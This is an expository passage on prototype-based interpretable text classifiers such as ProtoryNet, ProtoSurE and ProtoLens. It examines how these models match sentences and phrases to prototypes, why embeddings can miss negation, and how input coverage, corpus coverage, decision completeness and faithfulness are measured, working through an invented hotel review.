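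Even the large gap between averaging and logistic regression doesn't clearly show that sentence position matters. Where a review had fewer than ten sentences, Hong and colleagues filled the empty positions with the average of its scores. For such reviews, logistic regression with ten equal weights is the same as averaging, except that it learns its own cut-off. Its lead of 25.7 points on IMDB could therefore come partly from a better cut-off. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki also found some evidence that order matters little for sentiment: shuffling the sentences of Amazon reviews had almost no effect, although their model was weak. Shuffling ProtoryNet's matches before they reach the LSTM would be a more direct test, but Hong and colleagues don't report one.

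The listed matches don't determine the LSTM's prediction by themselves, whether its advantage comes from order or from the richer input. Hong and colleagues therefore explain the LSTM separately, using a method from *AdaAX* (Hong, Segre and Wang, 2022) that produces a deterministic finite automaton, a kind of flow chart. The reader starts at a fixed point, follows the arrow for the first sentence's prototype, then the arrow for the second, and continues until reaching a verdict. The method builds the chart by grouping the LSTM's similar hidden states and gradually merging the groups. More merging gives a smaller chart that agrees with the LSTM less often.

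The chart for Yelp agreed with the LSTM on 91.4% of the reviews. It also helped to diagnose one of the LSTM's mistakes, a negative review classified as positive. The customer complained that a shrimp dish lacked seasoning, then praised the service and atmosphere. The matching prototypes were a complaint about overcooked burgers followed by "I love this place", and the chart treats that sequence as positive.

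For about one review in twelve, though, the chart's prediction differs from the model's, so a reader can't rely on the chart for any particular review. Brief descriptions of the chart's patterns follow the model's predictions even less closely. Hong and colleagues explain two positive predictions by noting that the reviews open with a match to "I love this place" or to a prototype about a "yummy" lunch. But the negative review that begins "I used to LOVE this place" also opens with a match to "I love this place".

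### Adding up the sentences

ProtoSurE, the stand-in network by Wei and colleagues, scores each sentence with a linear layer and adds up the scores, without an LSTM. Anyone with the full list of similarities and weights could check the total by hand.

The full list of products is long, however, because every sentence has some similarity to every prototype. A four-sentence review and 20 prototypes give 80 products for each label, and ProtoSurE's simplified display shows only the largest for each sentence. ProtoryNet displays every match it uses, but not its rule for combining them. ProtoSurE's rule is a simple sum, which ignores the order of the sentences. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) lists this among its model's limitations, along with the assumption that each sentence makes sense by itself.

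ProtoSurE learns to imitate a large language model, so its training labels come from that model rather than from people. For hotel reviews, Wei and colleagues told the model to answer with a single letter, A for positive or B for negative. They collected 2,000 answers for each combination of language model and dataset. A separate method estimates which tokens influenced the language model most, and ProtoSurE gives those tokens more weight when it computes a sentence's embedding. This weighting improved its agreement with the language models by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

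The loss includes a diversity term and a term, absent from ProtoryNet's loss, that pulls each prototype toward a training sentence. The prototypes start as cluster centres and can move during training. The display shows the training sentence nearest to each prototype, so the prototypes are tied less closely to training sentences than ProtoryNet's are.

ProtoSurE learns quickly. After training on 128 hotel reviews, it gave the same label as Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, 96.5% of the time, and after 1,024 reviews, 98.4%. Across four language models and four datasets, agreement averaged 89.6%, with a low of 70.2% for a smaller Llama model that sorted encyclopedia entries into four categories.

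### Do the sentence scores reflect the language model?

Two models can agree on a label for different reasons, so Wei and colleagues also tested whether the sentences that most affect ProtoSurE's label affect the language model's. They deleted sentences from texts and checked how the language model's answer changed. The comparison methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, score individual tokens, so Wei and colleagues averaged those scores over each sentence.

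On hotel reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked highest changed the label in 21.6% of cases, against 20.5% for the best of the other methods. When sentences were deleted one by one in ranked order, the label changed after an average of 63.4% of the sentences with ProtoSurE's ranking and at least 69.4% with the others. Reviews whose label never changed counted as 100%. Across three language models and all four datasets, the figures were 16.5% against 13.2% for deleting only the top sentence, and 70.0% against 72.2% for deleting sentences one by one.

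ProtoSurE's ranking is only slightly better. The low rates don't necessarily mean that it picks the wrong sentences, because most reviews give several reasons for their verdict. Deleting the complaint about the staff may not change the label if "We won't be back" remains.

The results for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, are more worrying. One test deletes each sentence in turn and checks whether deleting higher-ranked sentences has a larger effect. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the effects, and a random one would average about 0. ProtoSurE did best on hotel reviews with −0.239, while the other methods scored between −0.289 and −0.368. All the methods therefore tended to give higher ranks to sentences with smaller effects.

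These tests also don't check the prototypes. If deleting "The staff ignored us for an hour" changes the language model's answer, that sentence mattered. But the test would give the same result whether ProtoSurE displayed "Nobody at reception would help us" or a sentence about parking beside it, because the language model never compared the review with either.

In the earlier version of the study, agreement with the language models levelled off at 20 to 40 prototypes, which fits the results of pruning ProtoryNet. But when Wei and colleagues tried up to 4,000, most of the deletion-based scores kept improving, especially up to 1,000 prototypes. The number that is enough to predict the label may therefore be too small to identify the sentences that matter, and a thousand prototypes are too many for a person to read through.

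Most importantly, ProtoSurE's explanations show how ProtoSurE reaches a label, which may differ from how the language model it imitates reaches it. Suppose a language model labels the hotel review negative because of the last sentence, while ProtoSurE reaches the same label mainly through the sentence about the staff. Even if every number in ProtoSurE's sum were correct, a manager who used it to understand the language model's label would blame the wrong sentence. Wei and colleagues warn that their explanations are only as faithful as the approximation behind them. In the one case in ten where the two models assign different labels, ProtoSurE explains a label that the language model did not give.

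## How are phrase prototypes found, and what context do they lose?

Phrases have no marker as simple as the full stop that usually ends a sentence. The four sentences of the hotel review contain exactly 100 shorter stretches of consecutive words, from "spotless" to "staff ignored us for an hour", and a model with phrase prototypes has to choose which of them to compare with its prototypes. A stretch may combine several opinions if it is too long, or omit words that give it its meaning if it is too short.

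### Windows, clauses and learned selections

The simplest method cuts the text every few words. Five-word pieces of the hotel review would include "hour. Breakfast was pricey but" and "worth it. We won't be", which split the remark about breakfast and mix it with two other subjects. A sliding window instead moves along one word at a time and yields 22 overlapping pieces. These include "was pricey but worth it", but also the two awkward pieces.

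The filters of a convolutional network already turn each sliding window of a few words into numbers, which a prototype layer can compare with the numbers for phrases from the training set. A 2021 model of this kind for sentiment classification performed about as well as ordinary convolutional networks. It also adjusted the number of its prototypes during training, which worked better than fixing the number in advance.

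Another method, from Nareti and colleagues, splits text at commas and semicolons. In the training phase that forms the prototypes, their model assigns each fragment to the single prototype it most resembles. The hotel review has no commas or semicolons, so this method would leave its sentences whole. That would keep "Breakfast was pricey but worth it" intact, but it would also keep the room and the view together.

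A model can also learn which words to select. Zhang, Gao and Ma (2022), in *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling*, object to comparing encoded vectors of whole sequences, because the encoding can make the explanation differ considerably from the original input. Their model, SESM, learns a set of concepts and selects words from the input for each one. It predicts the label from a weighted sum over the concepts. A reader can interpret a concept by comparing the words selected for it in this text with those selected in other texts. Three extra training terms encourage the model to select different words for different concepts, keep each concept's meaning stable across texts, and select words that are close together.

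SESM can select words that aren't adjacent, so it has more options than a method limited to windows of consecutive words. "Breakfast was pricey but worth it" has 21 stretches of consecutive words but 63 possible selections. A selection can preserve the guest's opinion, as "Breakfast … worth it" does, or reverse it, as "Breakfast … pricey" does. A reader who sees only the selected words can't tell which has happened.

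### How ProtoLens finds a span

ProtoLens uses fixed windows to find the right place in a text, then extracts a span of variable length. It first encodes each window separately with a pretrained language model such as MPNet, a relative of BERT. It then computes the cosine similarity between each prototype and each of the text's T windows.

The next step looks for the region of the text where the similarities are high. Wei and Zhu use a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted combination of bell curves. Each curve has a centre µ, a width σ and a weight π. A small neural network takes a prototype's list of similarities, converts it into an intermediate list of numbers h, and computes the centres and widths from that:

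µ = T × sigmoid(W_µ h + b_µ)

σ = exp(W_σ h + b_σ)

The sigmoid function gives a number between 0 and 1, so µ is a position between the start and the end of the text. The exponential function makes the width σ positive. The network sets the weights by "stick-breaking", in which the first curve takes a share of the total weight, the second takes a share of what is left, and so on. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, the first curve has weight 0.6 and the second has half of the remaining 0.4, which is 0.2. ProtoLens keeps only the curve with the largest weight and uses the span from that curve's µ − σ to its µ + σ.

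The hotel review has 22 sliding windows. If the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the width is 1 for a prototype about bad service, the centre is window 11, "staff ignored us for an", and the span runs from window 10 to window 12. Together these windows contain "The staff ignored us for an hour", which is a sensible span even though the middle window ends before "hour".

A span with hard edges would be difficult to train, because a small change in µ or σ usually wouldn't change which words it includes. Wei and Zhu's 2024 preprint describes a span with soft edges. A position x counts toward the span with strength

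min(max((R + σ − |µ − x|) / R, 0), 1)

where R sets how gradual the edges are. With σ = 1 and R = 2, positions up to 1 away from the centre count fully, a position 2 away counts half, and a position 3 away doesn't count at all.

The published equations aren't quite consistent. In the formula for the mixture, the bell curves describe similarity scores, which can't exceed 1, but µ is a position that can be as large as T. If the equations were followed literally, fitting the curves to the scores would pull every span toward the beginning of the text. That evidently doesn't happen, since one of the spans in Wei and Zhu's main example comes from the second-to-last sentence of a long review. Either the software differs from the equations, or the part of the training that rewards correct labels outweighs this effect.

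Each prototype gets only one span per text. If a guest complains about the staff at the start of a long review and again at the end, the service prototype can show only one of the complaints, unless the span also includes everything between them.

Finally, ProtoLens encodes the extracted span by itself and compares it with the prototype. The explanation shows the similarity from this second comparison, while the window similarities are used only to locate the span. ProtoLens then normalizes the scores and combines them in a weighted sum using logistic regression. For a two-class task, a total above zero means "positive".

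Wei and Zhu tried windows of one, three, five, seven and nine words, and five gave the best accuracy on every dataset. They suggest that shorter windows contain too little context and longer ones too much noise. This result is only about accuracy, so it doesn't show that five-word windows lead to the spans that make most sense to readers.

### From phrases to sentences and back

ProtoLens displays whole sentences beside its phrases because of the way it grounds its prototypes. Wei and Zhu sort all the training sentences into clusters and keep the 50 sentences nearest each cluster's centre as candidates. During training, they find the three candidates most similar to each prototype p, average their embeddings to get a point c, and move the prototype toward it:

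p′ = ω(p + τu) + (1 − ω)c, with ω = sigmoid(γ(d − τ))

Here d and u are the distance and direction from p to c, τ is the length of a normal step, and γ sets how sharply the rule switches between its two cases. When d is much larger than τ, ω is close to 1 and the prototype moves a distance τ towards c, but when d is much smaller, ω is close to 0 and the prototype moves to c itself. With τ = 1 and a sharp switch, a prototype 5 away from c ends up 4 away, and one 0.2 away moves to c.

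Unlike the prototypes of ProSeNet and ProtoryNet, a ProtoLens prototype need not correspond to any real text, so the reader has to work out what the three displayed sentences have in common. Sometimes this is easy, but in other cases the common theme doesn't match the span. In Wei and Zhu's example of a negative film review, the span "there was no character development" appears beside three sentences that call films boring, incoherent or predictable but don't mention characters. Wei and Zhu describe this prototype as capturing disappointment with character development, but judging by the displayed sentences, it seems to stand for boredom in general.

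Distinct prototypes also require a diversity term, and here the two versions of the paper disagree. Both define the term as

L_div = Σ (1 − cos(p_i, p_j)), summed over all pairs of prototypes

Two prototypes with a cosine of 0.9 add 0.1 to this sum, and two with a cosine of 0.2 add 0.8, so a larger sum means more variety. The 2024 preprint adds the term to the loss and describes minimizing it, which would make the prototypes more similar. The version Wei and Zhu published in 2025 correctly subtracts the term and describes maximizing it. Both versions report identical accuracies with and without the term on the five datasets they share, so the preprint's sign was probably a misprint rather than a flaw in the tested model.

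Even with the right sign, the term doesn't reliably prevent duplicates. For example, if two of four prototypes in two dimensions point north and the other two point south, the two pairs of duplicates add nothing to the sum and the four north-south pairs add 2 each, for a total of 8. Prototypes pointing north, east, south and west also give a total of 8. ProSeNet's diversity term would penalize the duplicates because it depends on how close each pair is, whereas this term depends only on the total. This term also has a very small weight in the loss, 0.001.

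### Adding up a film review

Wei and Zhu's main example is a positive review of *Welcome to Collinwood*, a comedy about a bungled heist. The explanation lists the three prototypes with the highest similarities. The last column of the table shows each similarity multiplied by its weight.

| Span from the review | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "highly entertaining flick" | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.697 |
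| "crime comedy that's often very funny" | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.136 |
| "some great actors playing these characters" | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.680 |

The products add up to 1.51, and the comedy accounts for only 9% of that. A reader who looked only at the similarities would overestimate the comedy's importance. From these three products alone, logistic regression would give "positive" a probability of 82%.

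The explanation shows only part of the calculation, because the model apparently has ten prototypes and seven are left out. Each of the seven can have a similarity of up to 0.549. The negative review in Wei and Zhu's other example activates three different prototypes, with weights of −0.956, −0.809 and −0.756. If both examples come from the same model, and these three prototypes each had a similarity of 0.5 with the positive review, they would contribute −1.26, reducing the total to 0.25 and the probability to 56%. The remaining four prototypes could raise or lower the total further, as could the constant term that logistic regression normally includes.

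The normalization step, RMSNorm, adds another uncertainty. It divides each of the K cosines by their root mean square,

r = √((c₁² + c₂² + … + c_K²) / K)

and often multiplies each result by a learned factor as well. Without such factors, the average square of the normalized scores is 1, so at least one score must be 1 or more in size. None of the listed similarities is that large, which suggests that they are the cosines before normalization. The numbers that logistic regression receives would then be different from the ones in the explanation.

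The size of the difference depends on the prototypes that the explanation leaves out. If the seven missing cosines were all 0.4, r would be 0.496 and the three listed products would add up to 3.05. If they were all 0.1, r would be 0.375 and the sum would be 4.03. A prototype can therefore change the contributions of the others even if its own weight is zero. Dividing every score by the same positive number mainly affects the model's confidence, because it doesn't change the sign of the weighted sum. A reader can't calculate that confidence from the three rows alone.

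### A span for every prototype

ProtoLens extracts a span for every prototype, even when the text never mentions the prototype's topic. If a review doesn't mention breakfast, the mixture still selects a span for a breakfast prototype, and the similarity still enters the sum. The method has no threshold below which a match counts as zero.

This matters most when a text and a prototype express opposite opinions about the same thing. In the opening illustration of Wei and Zhu's paper, a film review includes the words "script was well-crafted", and one of the prototypes is "The script is dull and uninspired". Wei and Zhu say this prototype is not activated and so contributes nothing. In their equations, however, every prototype gets a span, including this one. The most likely span is the praise of the script, since nothing else in the illustration is about scripts, and the similarity could be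 fairly high.

General-purpose embeddings often place a sentence close to its own negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used nine embedding models to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with a negated version. Eight models gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

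Cao tested this more widely with ten models, including a version of MPNet, on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which people consider roughly equivalent, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 51.57% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, it was closer to its partner in only 77.25% of cases. Cao concludes that these embeddings reflect topic and sentence structure more than negation.

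Cao also found a partial remedy, which is to give more weight to the embedding dimensions that best distinguish paraphrases from negations. This makes the similarity more sensitive to negation without retraining the encoder. A prototype network trained on sentiment labels may learn something similar, so the figures for general-purpose embeddings probably overstate the problem for ProtoLens. Even so, a high similarity in an explanation may indicate a shared subject rather than a shared opinion.

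Short spans have an advantage here as long as they contain the negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a 44-word sentence about research grants, in which extra funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning changed the embedding less than adding emphasis. A "not" makes up a much larger share of a five-word phrase than of a 44-word sentence, so it should affect the phrase's embedding more.

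The advantage becomes a disadvantage when the negation lies outside the span. Suppose a guest writes, "I can't say that the staff were friendly and helpful." The last five words form a window, "staff were friendly and helpful". Wei and Zhu display "The staff were friendly and helpful" among the sentences for the positive prototypes in their hotel model, so the window would match almost perfectly, but the prototype would express the wrong opinion. ProtoLens could choose a wider span, but the network that sets the width receives only the list of similarities, not the words, so it can't directly detect the "can't say" just before the span.

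Other kinds of context are even harder to capture with a longer span. The reviewer in Wei and Zhu's negative example asks, "where are some interesting characters?" Without the first two words, this reads as praise. The same reviewer predicts that the main characters will survive and adds "how original", which is sarcastic but also reads as praise on its own. Neither phrase is among the three spans listed in the explanation, and the model classifies the review correctly. But the model also has to extract a span from this review for the good-film prototypes, and phrases like these are the obvious candidates.

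### Why "never fails" is more than "never" plus "fails"

Researchers studying classifiers without prototypes have tried to measure how much a phrase's effect depends on the combination of its words. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, begin with the phrase "not interesting". One standard method measures a word's importance by removing it and seeing how the prediction changes. Removing "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so the word gets a negative score. Other methods divide the phrase's effect between its two words. Both approaches hide the fact that "interesting" is positive by itself and that "not" reverses it.

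Jin and colleagues therefore want explanations to have two properties. The first is non-additivity, which means that a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores. The second is context independence, which means that a phrase keeps the same score when the text around it changes. With both in place, the effect of combining two parts a and b is

interaction = score(a and b together) − score(a) − score(b)

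In an invented example, "interesting" scores 2, "not" scores −0.5 and "not interesting" scores −1.5, so the interaction is −3. The explanation can show all three scores as a tree, with the words at the bottom and the phrase above them.

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, build such trees from the top down. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it at the point where the two sides interact least, until only single words remain. To measure an interaction, it replaces words with blanks and records the probability that the classifier gives to its original label. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.9 with both "never" and "fails" present, 0.4 with only "never", 0.1 with only "fails" and 0.5 with neither. The interaction is then

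0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9

which is large, so HEDGE would keep the two words together until late in the process. The full method averages this quantity over different combinations of neighbouring spans, some present and some blank.

Chen, Zheng and Ji gave two classifiers a positive film review containing the phrase "never fails". BERT labelled it correctly, and HEDGE found a strong interaction between the two words. An LSTM labelled it negative, and HEDGE found that the LSTM had not captured the interaction. The same thing happened with "not a bad", where "bad" led the LSTM to the wrong label. In these examples the tree shows why one model is right and the other wrong, which a list of separate word scores would not.

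Chen, Zheng and Ji also measured how much the models depend on words staying together. They moved the words of each text's most important span to random places in the text and recorded how far the probability of the original label fell. On two sets of film reviews, it fell by an average of 12.4 and 10.3 percentage points for BERT, and by 1.6 and 1.2 points for a convolutional network. These results support using phrases instead of single words as the unit of explanation, at least for models like BERT.

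ProtoLens can represent an interaction inside a span, because the encoder processes the span's words together. If "never fails" falls within one span, its embedding can differ from what the two words would suggest separately. Across spans, however, logistic regression only adds contributions. If one prototype extracts "can't say" and another extracts "staff were friendly and helpful", the first cannot reverse the second. The spans are nearly context-independent, since the encoder receives nothing but the span, but they lack the next level of the tree, where the parts are combined.

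Encoding a phrase alone may also be a poor way to measure what it contributes to a sentence. Jin and colleagues scored phrases by several methods and compared the scores with people's ratings of how positive or negative the phrases were. When they gave BERT the phrase alone, the scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the ratings. Another method replaced the phrase's neighbours with 20 sets of plausible alternatives from a language model and averaged the effect of deleting the phrase across them. This raised the correlation to 0.66. With an LSTM, both methods had a correlation of about 0.56. BERT had trained on whole sentences, so isolated phrases were unlike its training data. ProtoLens trains on the spans it extracts, which may reduce the problem.

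In a different experiment, Chen, Zheng and Ji tested how well people could guess a classifier's label from a short phrase. They showed nine online workers the highest-scoring word or phrase, of up to five words, from each of 100 film reviews, and asked them to guess the label that the model had given the review or say that they couldn't. The guesses matched the LSTM's label 89% of the time, the convolutional network's 84% and BERT's 75%, although BERT was the most accurate of the three classifiers. Chen, Zheng and Ji see a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It may also be that BERT uses more of the review than fits in five words, or that HEDGE is worse at picking out the words that influence BERT's predictions.

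## When does an explanation cover the text, the data and the decision?

People could often guess a classifier's label from a phrase of at most five words, even though the phrase left out almost all of the review. Whether such an explanation is complete depends on what it is meant to cover. A guest might ask which of their remarks the model took into account. The model's designer might ask which kinds of review have no suitable prototype, and someone disputing a label might ask how much of the evidence for it the explanation shows. Researchers use "coverage" and "completeness" for all of these and a few other things, so each meaning needs its own definition.

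### Three measures for one review

Input coverage is the share of the relevant text in one input that the explanation matches to a sufficiently similar prototype:

input coverage = (relevant parts shown with a match of similarity θ or more) / (all relevant parts)

Corpus coverage is the share of a collection of texts that lie close to at least one prototype. It describes the whole set of prototypes and doesn't depend on what any one explanation shows:

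corpus coverage = (texts with similarity θ or more to some prototype) / (all texts)

Decision completeness is the degree to which the evidence shown determines the model's output. It is easiest to define for a model that adds up contributions c:

decision completeness = (sum of |c| over the contributions shown) / (sum of |c| over all contributions)

The absolute value bars mean that a contribution counts by its size, whether it raises or lowers the score. Without them, large contributions in opposite directions could cancel out and seem not to matter.

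Suppose a model splits the hotel review into five parts and adds up one contribution from each, but its explanation shows only the three largest contributions. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the review | Closest prototype | Similarity | Contribution to "negative" | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The room was spotless" | "spotlessly clean" | 0.9 | −0.8 | Yes |
| "the view was superb" | "great view from our window" | 0.7 | −0.4 | No |
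| "The staff ignored us for an hour" | "Nobody at reception would help us" | 0.8 | +1.2 | Yes |
| "Breakfast was pricey but worth it" | "overpriced" | 0.4 | +0.2 | No |
| "We won't be back" | "We will not stay here again" | 0.9 | +1.8 | Yes |

With θ = 0.6, the explanation covers three of the five parts, so input coverage is 60%. The contributions shown have a total size of 3.8 out of 4.4, so decision completeness is 86%. For corpus coverage, suppose the collection consists of this review and 199 others, with 1,000 parts in all. Four of this review's five parts have a close prototype. If 896 of the other 995 parts do too, corpus coverage is 90%.

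The remark about the view has a close prototype, so it counts toward corpus coverage, but it doesn't count toward input coverage because the explanation doesn't show the match. The remark about breakfast counts toward neither. Lowering the threshold θ to 0.4 would include it in corpus coverage, but only by matching it to the prototype "overpriced", which misrepresents what the guest wrote. Coverage figures are therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

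The measures can differ much more than this. If a model in effect used only "We won't be back", showing that one match would give a decision completeness of 100% and an input coverage of 20%. ProtoryNet has the opposite problem. It shows a match for every sentence, but an LSTM makes the decision, and a simple average of the scores couldn't replace it. Prototypes that cover 90% of the corpus still won't cover a review that complains only about being trapped in the lift, if none of them mentions lifts. And a model with prototypes only for staff and return visits might cover a small part of the corpus, yet fully explain a review that says "The staff ignored us. We won't be back."

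Faithfulness is separate from coverage. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed, even if it describes only part of it. The three rows in the example could be accurate and still omit two contributions. ProtoSurE could show every term of its own sum and still misrepresent the language model it imitates.

### How much of a film review do three phrases cover?

The simplest way to measure input coverage is to count words. In Wei and Zhu's explanation of the positive *Welcome to Collinwood* review, the three spans contain 3, 6 and 6 words. The review has 138, so they cover about 11% of it.

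Most of the words the explanation leaves out describe the plot or list the cast, and a phrase like "Michael Jeter is Toto" doesn't need a prototype. But the explanation also leaves out two opinions. The reviewer couldn't help laughing at the characters' misfortunes, and the review ends with "I certainly recommend it". One of the sentences displayed for the first prototype contains "I highly recommend it", but the explanation pairs that prototype with "highly entertaining flick" and doesn't connect the two recommendations.

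By this count, the review expresses five opinions and the explanation covers three, or 60%. The five sentences that contain those opinions have 38 words, and the explanation covers 15 of those words, or 39%. The explanation therefore covers 11%, 39% or 60% of the review, depending on the unit and on what counts as relevant.

Wei and Zhu's negative example shows more clearly why the raw share of words is a poor measure. Its three spans contain 28 of about 275 words, or 10%, almost the same share as before, but this time most of the omitted text is criticism. The reviewer numbers five problems with a disaster film. The spans cover the cheap special effects and the undeveloped characters, but leave out the lack of any explanation of the weather, the implausible shortage of experts, and the absence of a thought-provoking moment. The third span, about watching for the whole two hours, isn't on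 the reviewer's list.

A better measure needs someone to decide which text is relevant. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. The existing markings for film reviews often covered only enough text to justify the label, so the group hired people to mark all the supporting evidence in some of the reviews. Agreement between markers on 96 of these reviews was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high enough to measure input coverage, but differences of a few percentage points between two explanations would be hard to interpret.

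The boundaries of marked passages also cause trouble. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted passage as a match if the words it shares with a marked passage make up more than half of all the words in either. If a person marked "This is a highly entertaining flick", the prediction "highly entertaining flick" would fail because it shares exactly three of six words. If the person left out "This is", the same prediction would pass with three of four.

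### Which texts have no prototype nearby?

Corpus coverage is older than prototype networks. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, treated the choice of prototypes as a version of the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets that together contain every item. Each training example is a candidate prototype and covers all examples within a distance ε. A good set of prototypes covers as many examples of its own class as possible, covers few examples of other classes, and is small. Their method therefore tries to minimize

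cost = (examples with no prototype of their own class nearby) + (wrong-class matches) + λ × (number of prototypes)

Finding the exact minimum of the objective is impractical for large collections, so the method repeatedly adds the prototype that lowers the objective most and stops when none would lower it. Suppose "lovely room" lies near 40 positive texts that still have no prototype and near 3 negative ones. Adding it as a positive prototype lowers the objective by 37 − λ. Suppose "breakfast was pricey" lies near 12 negative texts that still have no prototype and near 12 positive ones, because satisfied guests mention high prices too. Adding it as a negative prototype would raise the objective by λ, so the method would leave those negative texts without a prototype. Low corpus coverage can therefore be deliberate, because the texts that are hardest to cover may be those that resemble both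 classes.

Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. The first prototype, a "1", covered 986 images of "1" and only four of other digits. People write "1" similarly, so seven prototypes were enough for its 1,005 examples, while the 1,194 examples of "0" needed 493. A network with the same number of prototypes for every class can't adapt to such differences, so if complaints about hotels are more varied than praise, it will cover the complaints less well.

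The most accurate version had 3,372 prototypes and misclassified 2.49% of the test images, compared with 3.09% when every training image served as a prototype. But after the first 458, each additional prototype covered only itself, so the other 2,914 improved accuracy but did not help summarize the training images. The first 458 can have covered at most 60% of those images, and the rest added at most 40 percentage points.

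The alternative is to keep the list short and show readers what it leaves out. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex collection. They add "criticisms", examples that the prototypes do not represent. Jitkrittum (2017), presenting the work under the same title, describes prototypes as majorities and criticisms as minorities, and notes that set cover and similar methods search only for the majorities.

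Their method, MMD-critic, compares how common each kind of example is in the data with how well the prototypes represent it. If a text has an average similarity of 0.30 to the whole collection but only 0.10 to the prototypes, the gap of 0.20 makes it a candidate for a criticism. In the hotel data, a plausible criticism is "Breakfast was pricey but worth it". Showing it wouldn't raise corpus coverage, but it would warn readers not to trust the nearest prototype for similar remarks. According to a published NIPS review of the paper, people in a pilot study performed best with both prototypes and criticisms. A pilot study is modest evidence, and the method's visual test used pictures of dogs, so the benefit for text remains a guess.

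A short list can also waste space on near-duplicates. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studies this problem for explanations made of training documents. Existing systems often show the documents with the largest estimated influence on an output, but these tend to be outliers that influence many outputs, or documents that resemble one another.

Schoenegger and Roth instead reward each new document for covering something that the others don't. Their rule builds on a function called facility location:

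F(S) = Σ_i max_{j in S} sim(i, j)

For every candidate document i, the function finds the most similar document in the chosen set S, then adds up these similarities. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, where A and B have a similarity of 0.9 and C has a similarity of 0.1 to both. Choosing A gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.0. Adding B then raises the total by only 0.1, while adding C instead raises it by 0.9. Unlike set cover, the function has no threshold, so a text can be partly covered. The full rule balances this gain against each document's influence.

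The score measures how well a weighted mixture of a set's documents reproduces the change that the explained example would make to the model in training. It is in decibels, where higher is better and 0 means the mixture does no better than predicting no change. With ten documents, choosing the most influential ones by a standard estimate scored −22.9, far below a random choice at −2.6. Choosing for coverage alone improved this only to −19.5. When the initial ranking came from simple word overlap, the ten best documents scored 22.2, and balancing overlap with coverage raised this to 30.0.

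The scoring rule may exaggerate the failure of the influential documents. The weights in the mixture must add up to 1, so a set of documents with very large effects can't be scaled down to fit. The *least* influential documents scored −0.1, which probably shows only that they change the model very little. This objection doesn't affect the finding that variety helped even where the ranking was already good. That finding suggests that a prototype network's three strongest matches aren't necessarily the best three to show, especially if all of them are about the staff. Schoenegger and Roth also stress that relevant examples are necessary for a faithful explanation but don't guarantee one.

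Yordanov and colleagues use "coverage" in another sense for their Prototype Transformer. They gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, the ten text sequences that most strongly activated each prototype, and asked it to name the main theme and score from 1 to 10 how many of the ten contained it. The average was 7.88, compared with 7.86 for the best alternative method of finding readable features and 4.03 for a null model. With a standard deviation of about 2, the difference between the top two is negligible. The score measures how well a name fits a prototype's own examples, so it is evidence about grounding. A network could score 10 for every prototype even if it had no prototypes for most of its corpus.

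### How much of the decision do the matches determine?

Many models don't add up separate contributions, so the formula for decision completeness doesn't apply to them directly. The usual substitute is a removal test, like the sentence deletions that Wei and colleagues used to check ProtoSurE. DeYoung and colleagues define two such tests. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the full text x, and r is the evidence shown, then

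comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence drops when the evidence is removed. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the evidence alone gives nearly the same probability as the full text.

The explanation in the hotel example passes both the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. All the contributions add up to 2.0, which corresponds to an 88% probability of "negative". Without the three parts shown, the sum is −0.2 and the probability is 45%, so comprehensiveness is 0.43. With only those three parts, the sum is 2.2 and the probability is 90%, so sufficiency is −0.02.

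But a sufficiency score can make an incomplete explanation look nearly perfect. "We won't be back" alone contributes 1.8, for a probability of 86%, so an explanation that showed only this part would have a sufficiency of 0.02, although it shows only 41% of the evidence by size. This is because the other four contributions happen to almost cancel out. A manager could predict the label from this explanation, but wouldn't learn that the staff counted heavily against the hotel and the room in its favour.

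DeYoung and colleagues also average each of the two tests over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, as ranked by an explanation method. The table shows their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. Attention and gradients come from inside the classifier, while LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions for altered copies of the text. The second column shows how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked as evidence.

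| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME was best at finding words that affected the prediction, but its ranking of words agreed with people's judgments hardly more than a random order did. Attention was best at finding the words that people considered relevant. These results show that input coverage and decision completeness can differ in real data. An explanation can include most of what a reader thinks matters and still miss much of what the model used.

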